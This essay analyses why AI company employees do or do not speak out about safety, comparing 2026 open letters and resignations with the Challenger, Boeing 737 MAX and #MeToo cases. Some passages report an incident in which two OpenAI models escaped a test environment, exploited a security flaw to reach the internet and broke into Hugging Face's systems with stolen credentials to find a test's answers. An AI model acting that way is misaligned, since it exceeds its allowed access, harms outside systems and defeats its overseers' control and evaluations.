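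Three famous AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a safety committee led by directors and safety managers, but neither provided the independent organisation that staff had asked for.

The signers faced different risks. OpenAI could no longer fire its former employees, but it could still sue them if they revealed secrets. Current employees could lose their jobs and their unvested equity. The letter contained no secrets, which made it safer to sign but less persuasive.

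Seven people had spoken under their own names. If that had been enough for the colleagues with the next-lowest thresholds for speaking, more names should have appeared over the following months. A few insiders complained to the SEC that July without naming themselves publicly, and all 16 cases that the AI Whistleblower Initiative collected from 2025 and early 2026 came from unnamed sources. The signers had asked companies to make it safer to speak, and most of their colleagues seem to have waited for that to happen.

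### A letter about where others stood

In February 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted Anthropic to lift its limits on military use of its models. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and employees of both companies published "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to refuse the same demands.

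Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 from Google. About half the signers withheld their names, but the organisers had verified that every signer worked at one of the two companies. The organisers worked for neither company and said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group.

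The signers described their problem in terms close to Michael Chwe's for common knowledge. They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they wanted to create "shared understanding".

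Verified anonymous signatures can help with this, and can even increase the number of people who sign by name. Suppose 200 employees will sign openly at once, another 200 will sign only anonymously, and 100 more will sign openly once they see 300 signatures of any kind. If the organisers accept only named signatures, the letter gets 200. If they also accept anonymous ones, the first 400 people sign, the last 100 follow, and the letter ends up with 300 names. This works only if readers trust the verification. It also does less for an employee who wants to know whether her friends or manager have signed, because she can't see who the anonymous signers are.

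The letter had nearly a thousand signers when TechRadar wrote about it, more than twice the number Engadget had reported. By then, more people had heard of the letter, and the Pentagon had carried out its threat against Anthropic, which gave them a new reason to sign. Early signatures may also have encouraged later ones, but the first two explanations are simpler.

Signing may not have felt very dangerous at OpenAI. Sam Altman had told staff in a memo that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, so the signers were asking him to keep a position he had already taken. Google's employees had a precedent from 2018, when thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. Even so, TechRadar reported that both companies were negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic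 had rejected.

### When the chief executive signs too

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed the details of the incident at Hugging Face. Two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, found a previously unknown security flaw that let them onto the internet, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's systems. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

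"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers that day, all from companies building frontier models. They warned that AI systems might soon do so much of the work of building new AI that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing that progress.

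The signers wanted companies to be able to slow down later, with a third party checking that they all did, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favours much stronger measures, thought the letter was too little, too late.

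The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that Amodei's name was missing when he first looked and appeared later that day. He guessed that Amodei had held back to avoid pressuring his employees, or that the organisers had deliberately kept him out of it until they published. Anthropic's official account endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's seemed to as well, although Altman did not sign.

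Alexander argued that the letter mattered because everyone at these companies now knew that "being pro-slowdown is executive-suite-approved", and knew that their colleagues knew it too. An engineer at Anthropic could now support a slowdown without worrying that it would hurt her career. Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta had less reassurance. Senior colleagues, including Meta's chief scientist and DeepMind's head of AI safety, had signed, but Alexander saw no endorsement from either company or its chief executive.

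Approval from above also makes each signature weaker evidence of what the signer thinks. Suppose half of a company's staff want a slowdown. When signing the letter is risky, 40% of them sign, along with 2% of the rest. In total, 21% of the staff sign, and 95% of the signers want a slowdown. After the chief executive signs, the two rates might rise to 70% and 30%. Half the staff would then have signed, but only 70% of the signers would want a slowdown.

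"Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signers on its first day, more than 1,200 on the next and more than 1,300 by September. Roughly 87% of the September total had signed within a day, so the organisers had probably collected most of the names beforehand. In a public cascade, most people would join after seeing others do so. This letter looks more like the three assistants who meet in one room and agree to speak on the same day. A cascade may have happened earlier, as employees privately told each other that they had signed, but outsiders couldn't have seen it.

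Two outside groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter. Alexander put about a 30% chance on a rumour that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind it. Rival companies could breach competition law by agreeing among themselves to slow down, so they would have had a reason to let their employees ask for a slowdown instead. If the rumour is true, the letter is evidence of what the companies wanted, but very little evidence of what their staff had been afraid to say.

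Shakeel Hashim, editor of the publication *Transformer*, saw the letter as a message between companies. Each thinks that stopping alone would put it at a disadvantage and achieve nothing, because its rivals would carry on. If all of them are willing to stop once the others do, their thresholds are very high and none will go first, so it helps for each to know that the others are willing. Hashim pointed out that reaching an agreement with China would remain a harder problem.

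The letter did not commit anyone to much. Altman had said that OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face incident. Nolan reported that on 28 August, a month after the letter, the company began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who agreed

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on Tuesday 8 September (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In seven posts he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". He suggested that the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

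Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees receive no equity until they have worked there for six. On the median package for an Anthropic engineer, six months of equity would be worth about $120,000 to $160,000 when granted. He gave up that equity and everything that would have vested later, a sacrifice smaller than that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave up most of his family's wealth. Coxon still has equity in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly, so his warning could have cost him money there too.

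Coxon based his case on a prediction and on his account of what colleagues said in private, rather than on evidence of a hidden failure. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would have to, because people cut corners when they are under pressure to race.

Several people still working at Anthropic, including Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, publicly agreed with him. Marks wrote that companies keep building despite the danger because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. In his view, nobody can yet be sure of aligning these systems, though researchers can "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

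OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time "calls for extreme caution", and two members of its safety staff said in a personal capacity that the companies should slow down. Press reports and blogs name or describe fewer than ten supporters at the two companies. Others may have posted without a journalist noticing.

Four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which said that companies must improve their models more slowly and that events of the past few months had convinced him of this. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban.

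The essay may owe little to Coxon. Amodei had signed the July letter, and a detailed plan for regulating an industry would be hard to write in four days, so he had probably begun the essay before the resignation. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. A company in that position could gain from a slowdown that holds its rivals back.

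*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, set out principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Amodei wanted the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, but still opposed a general pause.

### Did silent people begin to speak?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called the response to Coxon a preference cascade, meaning that people stopped hiding a view once they saw others express it. Paddo agrees. In this view, one researcher's resignation was only a claim until senior people with jobs to lose confirmed it and made it a disclosure. Paddo writes that earlier safety researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but their colleagues had stayed silent.

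The replies partly meet the definition of a disclosure cascade. Hubinger and Marks were answering Coxon, so his posts evidently prompted theirs, but it is much less clear that he prompted them to say anything they had been hiding.

Pachocki had signed the letter in July, and Amodei had signed it too. On Sunday 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki published a blog post calling a race towards self-improving AI risky. He wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and also favoured binding rules. Hubinger, Marks and Benton are safety researchers, who work on the assumption that advanced AI could be dangerous. Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, more than 10% within a decade, was striking, but anyone who had followed the field would have expected him to be worried.

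Coxon also asked other researchers to "call for different conditions". If his example had made leaving easier, more resignations should have followed. Three and a half weeks later, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) surveyed dissent at the frontier companies and named no other resignation like his. But three and a half weeks is a short time in which to give up a well-paid job, especially for someone with equity about to vest.

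Any cascade may have been small because many of the people willing to speak out had already signed the July letter. It had given anyone willing to say that AI was moving too fast a chance to do so alongside a thousand colleagues. Those who stayed silent presumably had a higher threshold for speaking out, disagreed with the letter, or had something more damaging to disclose than a general fear.

So the episode mainly brought a known view to a much larger audience. It also disclosed a little, because Marks and Hubinger said bluntly, as employees, what a carefully worded letter had left vague. The signers in July had asked for tools to slow AI down, but in September senior Anthropic employees wrote that AI could kill everyone and that their company had no clear plan to prevent it.

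### Why this resignation and not the earlier ones?

Two safety researchers had resigned with similar warnings before Coxon, and one of them had a far more senior job.

| Who resigned | Position | Date | Views on X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jan Leike | Joint head of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Member of Anthropic's safeguards team | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
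| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher at Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 115 million in a day, 169 million by 13 September |

Leike had written that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Sharma that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the three and concluded that Coxon's argument was not obviously different from the other two. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the same danger. One person can account for several views, and the counts cover different lengths of time, but neither problem could explain the 28 to 1 gap in views between Coxon and Leike.

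Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the AI industry because of data centres. Three polling and research groups dated the change to February and March 2026, when opposition to data centres first became a majority view. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them quickly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about their electricity bills. Leike and Hinton had resigned before data centres were a political issue, and Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning.

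The timing fits, but the subject fits less well. Someone can object to a data centre because of their electricity bill without thinking that AI will kill anyone. People who already distrust an industry may be readier to believe the worst about it, but none of the polls Lichtenberg cites tested whether opponents of data centres were the people who shared Coxon's posts.

The security incidents are a better explanation. In 2024 Leike warned about something that might happen. By September 2026 OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems without anyone asking them to. Lambert thinks this and AI's new results in mathematics made people outside the industry pay attention. The incidents can also explain why insiders spoke, because Marks cited them in his reply to Coxon.

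The July letter followed the news about Hugging Face so closely that the incident probably did more to produce it than earlier speakers did, which counts somewhat against a cascade. If hundreds of researchers learn that a model has escaped, many may speak for that reason and not because others have.

Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. He notes that this can happen as easily to a true warning as to a false one, so 169 million views are no evidence that Coxon is more likely to be right than Leike was. A cascade can start for nearly arbitrary reasons, such as the time of day or which accounts repost something first.

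A small difference in how much each view spread the post might explain why Coxon's reached so many more people than Leike's. Suppose a post begins with one million views, and each view leads on average to r more through reposts and news coverage. If r is below 1, the total is 1 million ÷ (1 − r). With r at 0.84 the post gets 6.25 million views, close to Leike's total, and with r at 0.994 it gets about 167 million, close to Coxon's. An 18% increase in r therefore multiplies the audience by almost 27, so it is risky to assume that a large difference in audience had an equally large cause. The drawback is that this explanation would fit any post that went viral.

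Critics noticed that Coxon had help. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive story 18 minutes before his posts appeared, and three AI policy accounts shared the posts within 15 minutes, according to paddo. Daniel Kokotajlo also appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast that day. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026), a hostile critic of the AI safety movement, saw an apparent "coordinated effort" to publicise the resignation.

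Lambert agrees there was coordination but calls it opportunistic. He suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups about his plan and asked them to amplify it, which is normal practice. He doubts that anyone, including Coxon, expected the result. Coordination can explain the first hour better than the following week, since plenty of people arrange press coverage without reaching 100 million views. The Weinstein investigation also took months of preparation, which did not make the women's accounts less true.

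Neither Lambert nor paddo says that the preparation extended to the colleagues who replied. If some of them had agreed in advance to back Coxon, they would have been closer to a group that had decided to go public together, and their support would be weaker evidence of what an unprepared colleague would do.

According to Paddo, the posts spread because insiders confirmed them. But Hubinger and Marks may have replied because the posts were already spreading. Comparing the times of their replies with hourly view counts would help decide between the two explanations.

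Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to pause AI development, but he had started it before Coxon resigned. Hostility to data centres, the incidents, luck and press coordination could together explain all this attention, even if AI insiders had become no more willing to speak.

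### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

Until October 2026, leading researchers had good reason to think they could criticise their employers in public. Curi reports that the best are so scarce that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that companies largely let them post what they like on X. After some researchers at OpenAI openly criticised a political group that opposed AI regulation, the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give the group another $25 million. Employees also said they had helped persuade OpenAI to support new AI laws in several states, though the company attributed its positions to what it saw in its own technology.

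People with the most equity may have the most to lose by speaking out, but they also have the most bargaining power, because a company that fires one of them may lose their next discovery to a rival. Most employees don't have this protection, so what a few famous researchers can say is a poor guide to what everyone else can safely say.

On 1 October, OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three researchers who it said had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

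The three then published a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes their account and the company's reply. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and gave him no further details. OpenAI had itself brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job.

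Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing any material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three of them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

On 9 October OpenAI answered that the researchers had broken clear policies and committed a "breach of trust", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information the researchers had shared or with whom. Without those details outsiders cannot tell who is right, and both sides may be partly right. A researcher can break a rule about documents for the sake of safety, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against someone it finds troublesome.

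Korbak was talking to investigators his employer had invited, so none of this was whistleblowing of the usual kind. A conversation with METR is not among the reports that California's SB 53 protects, so the law might not have protected him even if he had been warning METR of a serious danger.

The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI had discussed their dismissals, internally and publicly, had damaged its culture of open disagreement about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in. A colleague who reads both the researchers' account and OpenAI's can't see the evidence. If she thinks there is even a one-in-three chance that OpenAI was punishing people for putting safety first, she has a new reason to keep quiet, and OpenAI's denial removes that reason only if she believes it.

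The three who were dismissed still spoke publicly, writing their letter and posting on X under their own names. But they had already lost their jobs, so they had less to lose than their former colleagues. Insiders were still willing to speak to a reporter a month after the dismissals, when people described internal tests at Anthropic and OpenAI to Axios in November. They spoke anonymously, but their subject was more sensitive than a general fear of AI, so they might have insisted on anonymity in September too, before the dismissals.

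## Where does the comparison between harassment and AI safety hold, and where does it fail?

A worried AI engineer has more in common with engineers who worked on the space shuttle *Challenger* and the Boeing 737 MAX than with Weinstein's accusers. Before *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, and before two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, engineers feared that something they were helping to build would kill people, and they had to decide whom to tell. Outsiders can only guess what most AI staff think in private, but they know much more about these earlier engineers because investigators questioned them and read their memos and emails.

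### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the launch site might cool to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. The rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints stiffened in the cold. During the coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had leaked past some of the seals. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol advised NASA by telephone that evening not to launch below 53°F.

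NASA's booster managers objected, and Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, about ten engineers took part in the half-hour discussion. Boisjoly recalled that only he and Arnold Thompson kept arguing hard against the launch. He said nobody in the room had spoken in favour of it, though some later said they would have supported it. A senior executive then told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The executives approved the launch, and seven people died.

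Thiokol's engineers had heard one another's objections, so pluralistic ignorance is a poor explanation for why they went no further. Boisjoly told the commission that managers had a right to hear engineers out and then decide. Another engineer, Brian Russell, told The Public's Radio that he still regrets not saying, when the call with NASA resumed, that some people at Thiokol disagreed. Four senior officials responsible for the launch never learned of the objections. The commission thought these officials would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts.

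Afterwards Thiokol ordered its engineers not to talk publicly. On 10 February a NASA manager told a closed hearing that everyone had concluded the temperature was no problem. Allan McDonald, who supervised the engineers, said from the back of the room that Thiokol had recommended against launching. Ten days later NPR broadcast the details, which Boisjoly and his colleague Bob Ebeling had provided anonymously. Ebeling called the five engineers who had led the push for a delay the "Five Lepers", according to Axios (2026).

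McDonald's interruption may have encouraged the others. But the commission was already investigating and took testimony from the engineers, so they might have spoken anyway. If this was a cascade, it involved a handful of people and began after the disaster.

### Boeing before and after the crashes

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer who had raised concerns about the plane's sensor data, resigned in protest in 2015. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), he recalls a manager telling him, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), other engineers foresaw in June 2016 some of the problems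 that led to the first crash, but colleagues largely dismissed their concerns or did too little about them.

Many others had a complaint of some kind. In November 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees who check its designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Of the more than 520 who answered, 39%, or about 200 people, said they had experienced undue pressure. The House committee obtained the survey from a whistleblower.

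Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the 737 MAX, warned the head of the 737 programme in June 2018 that exhausted staff were making mistakes. He asked Boeing to pause the production line. The company did not, and he retired that August. After the first crash killed 189 people in October, he wrote to the chief executive, the company's lawyers and finally every member of the board. The second crash, which killed 157, came less than three weeks after his letter to the board.

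After Pierson testified in public in December 2019, one of the people he had urged the FAA to interview contacted him and offered to talk to the agency, a small but clear case of one disclosure prompting another. Seven people, including Pierson and Ewbank, took their concerns to the Senate committee and agreed to let it name them. In December 2020 Congress extended whistleblower protection to the staff of aircraft manufacturers.

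A much larger wave of reports followed a failure that killed nobody, when a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight on 5 January 2024. The FAA received 126 whistleblower reports about Boeing between that day and the end of May, compared with 11 in all of 2023, according to Bloomberg News' *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024). That is about 28 times the 2023 rate. The legal protection had been in place for three years by then, so it cannot explain the timing, although it may have made more people willing to report after the blowout.

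It is harder to tell whether the reports encouraged one another, because the accident gave everyone at Boeing the same reason to speak at the same time. Reports to the company's internal safety channel rose more than 500% in the first quarter, but a spokesperson told Fox Business that Boeing had been promoting the channel. A Senate inquiry opened in March, and more whistleblowers approached it afterwards. Fortune (2024) reported that a lawyer for two Boeing whistleblowers who died that spring said their deaths had motivated others to come forward. Monthly figures would help separate these causes. If most of the 126 reports came in January, the accident probably prompted them, while a rise from March onwards would point to the inquiry and the earlier whistleblowers.

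Engineers can produce a wave of disclosures, but at Boeing it took a very public failure to prompt one. The AI incident most like the door panel failure is the break-in at Hugging Face, which also killed nobody and came shortly before more than a thousand AI staff signed the letter of July 2026.

### What keeps people silent in both fields

Engineers who spoke up early faced retaliation, as people in Hollywood did. Thiokol demoted McDonald and relented only when members of Congress threatened its future NASA contracts. The members also demanded protection for the other engineers, so his colleagues faced less risk than he had. At Boeing, two employees who worked on aircraft doors said that after the panel blew off, the company moved them to places they called "Boeing prison" and "a cage", according to Fortune (2024). A few famous AI researchers are better protected than any of these people,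 but for most AI staff the comparison holds.

The two cases are less alike in how uncertain people are about their colleagues. Many of the women Weinstein harassed believed they were the only ones. AI researchers discuss extinction at parties, so few of them can think that nobody else is afraid, but they know less about what their colleagues would do. Russell knew that other Thiokol engineers opposed the launch, but he could not know whether anyone would support him if he interrupted the call. People may also stay silent because they agree with management, as some in that room apparently did. An AI engineer could therefore be as wrong to assume that all her quiet colleagues share her fear as to assume that none of them do.

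In both fields, contracts silenced people who were likely to speak out early. OpenAI and Anthropic dropped their bans on criticism in 2024, so at those two companies this part of the comparison now applies mainly to employees who know confidential facts. Those employees' disclosures would be the most useful.

### Ten witnesses and ten colleagues

A woman who reports harassment describes something that happened to her, whereas an engineer who says AI could kill everyone is making a forecast. The engineer's colleagues may make the same forecast from the same evidence.

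Suppose the sceptical listener from the earlier calculation, who starts at 20%, hears an engineer report a safety test result that is five times as likely if a model is dangerous as if it is safe. The listener believes her account of the result. If nine colleagues then say the same result worries them, the listener learns nothing more about the model. Each colleague might also have a weak clue of their own, such as an odd answer that is 1.2 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one.

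| What the listener hears | Odds multiplied by | Resulting probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One engineer reports the test result | 5 | 56% |
| Ten colleagues report the same result | 5 | 56% |
| Ten colleagues report it, and each adds a weak independent clue | 31 | 89% |
| Two independent witnesses, each as strong as the test | 25 | 86% |
| Ten independent witnesses, each as strong as the test | 9.8 million | almost 100% |

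Ten colleagues who each have a little evidence of their own therefore provide slightly more evidence than two independent witnesses. The last row is an upper bound even for harassment, because accusers may have read each other's accounts and so may not be independent.

Researchers who study business forecasts have reached similar numbers. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

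n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, that comes to 2.7. Gaba, in *Question the Consensus of Experts*, gives a similar rule of thumb, that ten similar experts may be worth two or three independent ones. He also cites research that found an average correlation of 0.6 among managers' sales forecasts. At that level ten managers are worth 1.6 independent forecasters, and even a thousand are worth only 1.7.

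AI researchers' errors may be more or less correlated than those of sales managers, but AI researchers read the same papers, use similar tests and often know one another, so they could make the same mistakes. If a group of them raises a concern, one researcher at another company who has tested a different model and never compared notes with the group could add more evidence than nine of its members.

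Warnings that rest on the same evidence can still be right, and a listener who demands certainty about the future will reject true warnings along with false ones. Thiokol's engineers all relied on the same few flights, and one of those seemed to weaken their case because gas had also escaped on a launch at 75°F. NASA's managers wanted proof that the seals would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, later pointed out that nobody could have proved they would all fail, since five of them held on the day.

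For reports of specific events, however, corroboration works as it does for harassment. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee's Inquiry into Boeing's Safety and Quality Practices* (2024) describes accounts of lost or defective parts from people at three Boeing factories. Sam Mohawk said that the 737 factory was losing hundreds of defective parts. Merle Meyers, at another factory, supplied forms, some from as early as 2002, that workers had used to take back scrapped parts. At a third, John Barnett had complained to the FAA in 2017, and the agency confirmed that 53 defective parts were missing.

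The later witnesses could have heard about Barnett, so their accounts weren't fully independent. But they described different events at different places, and an inspector could count the parts. If an AI company skipped a safety test, the engineer who should have run it, the manager who approved the release and a colleague who found the report blank could corroborate one another in the same way.

### Paid to build what they fear

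An AI engineer who says her work may kill people invites the question of why she does it. Weinstein's accusers faced many unfair questions about their conduct, but they had not made him dangerous. In this respect, engineers are more like the employees who arranged his meetings. An engineer may delay speaking because she would have to admit that she helped create the danger, and she has more to admit the longer she has worked on it. Bob Ebeling blamed himself for thirty years after the Challenger disaster, even though he had tried to stop the launch.

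A warning is more convincing when the speaker loses by giving it. Suppose a campaigner against AI would issue a warning 80% of the time if a system were dangerous and 40% of the time if it were safe. For a well-paid engineer, the figures might be 10% and 1%. If a sceptical listener initially puts the chance of danger at 20%, the campaigner's warning raises that estimate to 33%, and the engineer's raises it to 71%. The engineer's silence lowers it only from 20% to about 19%, because she would probably have kept quiet either way. Silence from highly paid engineers is therefore very weak evidence that their work is safe.

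Being paid to build AI makes warnings rarer than the comparison with harassment would suggest, but it makes a warning stronger evidence only when the speaker has something to lose by giving it. An engineer who keeps her equity may even gain if investors take her warning as a sign that her company's technology is powerful.

### No single person to remove

Weinstein's company could respond to the allegations by dismissing him. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Jacob Coxon's warning offered no remedy as definite as that. Coxon named no leader who should resign and no project that a company could stop. If he is right that companies are racing one another, dismissing one chief executive would not end the race.

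The contrast is only partial. Most people who wrote "me too" also named nobody, and some of the movement's lasting effects, such as the laws on NDAs, did not depend on removing a particular man. Even within one company, dismissing someone does not always solve the problem. In December 2019 Boeing replaced its chief executive with David Calhoun, a director who had received both of Pierson's letters to the board and, according to Pierson, answered neither. In 2021, 35% of respondents to an FAA survey of Boeing's safety representatives were still concerned about undue influence, and three years later the door panel blew off.

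Still, Weinstein's quick dismissal probably helped #MeToo spread, and AI staff seldom get such a clear sign that speaking up can work. They could get one by asking for something a single company can do, as Pierson did when he asked Boeing to stop one production line. Staff who ask a company to delay a particular model until testing is finished can see within weeks whether it agrees, while a warning about the whole industry may never get a visible answer.

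### When the boss agrees

Weinstein denied the accusations, but the heads of several AI companies have said that AI could be catastrophic, so an employee who says the same discloses little. She may also see less need to speak if she thinks her leaders already understand the danger.

Agreement from executives is not much protection, however. Thiokol's executives at first agreed with their engineers and recommended in writing against launching. They withdrew the recommendation the same evening under pressure from NASA, their most important customer, whose $800 million contract with the company was due for renewal that year. When Pierson complained that staff were exhausted, the head of the 737 programme replied that quality came first and the schedule second, but production continued to speed up.

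An AI executive may be just as sincere about the risk and still give way to a customer or a competitor in the same way. An employee can then disclose that the company set aside its own caution in a particular decision, which her chief executive has not already said. The two fields therefore differ a lot when insiders voice general fears, but only a little when they criticize what a company has done.

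One disclosure can be enough when the people in charge don't know about a problem. If one engineer had reached the senior launch officials in January 1986, they might have postponed the *Challenger* launch without a cascade of disclosures. AI executives already know that many of their researchers are afraid, so hearing it from one more is unlikely to change their plans. But they may not know that a team skipped a test, so one person reporting that could be enough.

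### Evidence that is dangerous to publish

The comparison fails when the evidence of an AI risk is itself dangerous to publish. A woman who describes an assault doesn't help anyone commit another, and Boisjoly's best evidence, largely photographs of soot on old seals, was also harmless. But an AI engineer might find a series of questions that makes a model explain how to produce a deadly virus. If she publishes the questions, she helps the people she is worried about. If she publishes only her conclusion, her colleagues at other companies can't check it, and those who repeat it add no evidence of their own.

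She could still say when the test took place, how many people saw the result and what the company did about it. A journalist or regulator could use these details to find other witnesses without learning the questions. Most of what insiders might disclose, such as a broken promise or a hurried release, contains nothing a criminal could use. This difference is serious for a small class of evidence, and companies could easily exaggerate how large that class is.

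### A small pool

Millions of people had something to disclose in October 2017, while frontier AI companies employ thousands. Suppose one person in 10,000 would speak before anyone else had. A group of a million would include about 100 such people. A company with 3,000 employees would have a 74% chance of including none, so its staff could stay silent indefinitely even if all of them were ready to follow someone else.

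Members of a small group are also easier to single out. A woman who wrote "me too" was one of millions, but if only five people saw a test result, their employer has only five people to suspect of disclosing it. News spreads quickly among colleagues, though, so the first person to speak out at a small company doesn't need to be famous for everyone there to hear of her.

Insiders also don't need to come forward in numbers as large as #MeToo's to have an effect. Two engineers speaking to NPR gave the public its first detailed account of the argument before the *Challenger* launch, and seven whistleblowers helped the Senate committee write and oversee a new law. The size of the pool of insiders makes it harder to predict whether anyone will speak, but it matters less once someone with good evidence has spoken.

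### Could a cascade spread a mistaken fear?

Forlini suggests that Coxon's lack of detail might make it easier for other researchers to speak, because they would not feel they had to prove anything. She would welcome that, although she wants later speakers to be more specific. She may well be right that it would lower the threshold for speaking. But a warning that requires no proof is also easier to give when it is wrong, so each warning would be less informative. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom Forlini quotes, accused Coxon of spreading fear without evidence and predicted that this would lead to "terrible policy".

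A mistaken forecast can also go uncorrected for a long time. Journalists and courts can examine a claim about what a man did in a hotel room, and the accused can answer it, but nobody can check in 2026 whether AI will kill everyone by 2030. Each year without a disaster will look like evidence against the fear, but that can be misleading too. Space shuttles flew about two dozen times with seals that engineers knew to be faulty, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that people had come to treat the damage as normal because it had not yet caused a disaster.

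Even a disaster may not show that the people who gave warning understood the danger. Pierson feared that tired workers would build defects into the 737 MAX, and he was right that Boeing put its schedule ahead of safety. But the House committee found no evidence that the production problems he identified had contributed to either crash. The planes crashed largely because of a design flaw in the MCAS software, which some engineers had noticed but Pierson knew nothing about. If a hundred colleagues had joined him in 2018, Boeing might have stopped the production line, inspected every wire and still sent the planes out with the same software.

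A false alarm could also do more harm in AI than at Thiokol. Thiokol's contract set a penalty of $10 million for a delay caused by its rockets, so a false alarm would have cost the company at most that sum and delayed NASA. A long slowdown in AI could delay medical treatments for millions of people. If the fear behind it were mistaken, that would be hard to discover, because no catastrophe would happen whether the fear was right or wrong.

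## What could make it less costly to speak first?

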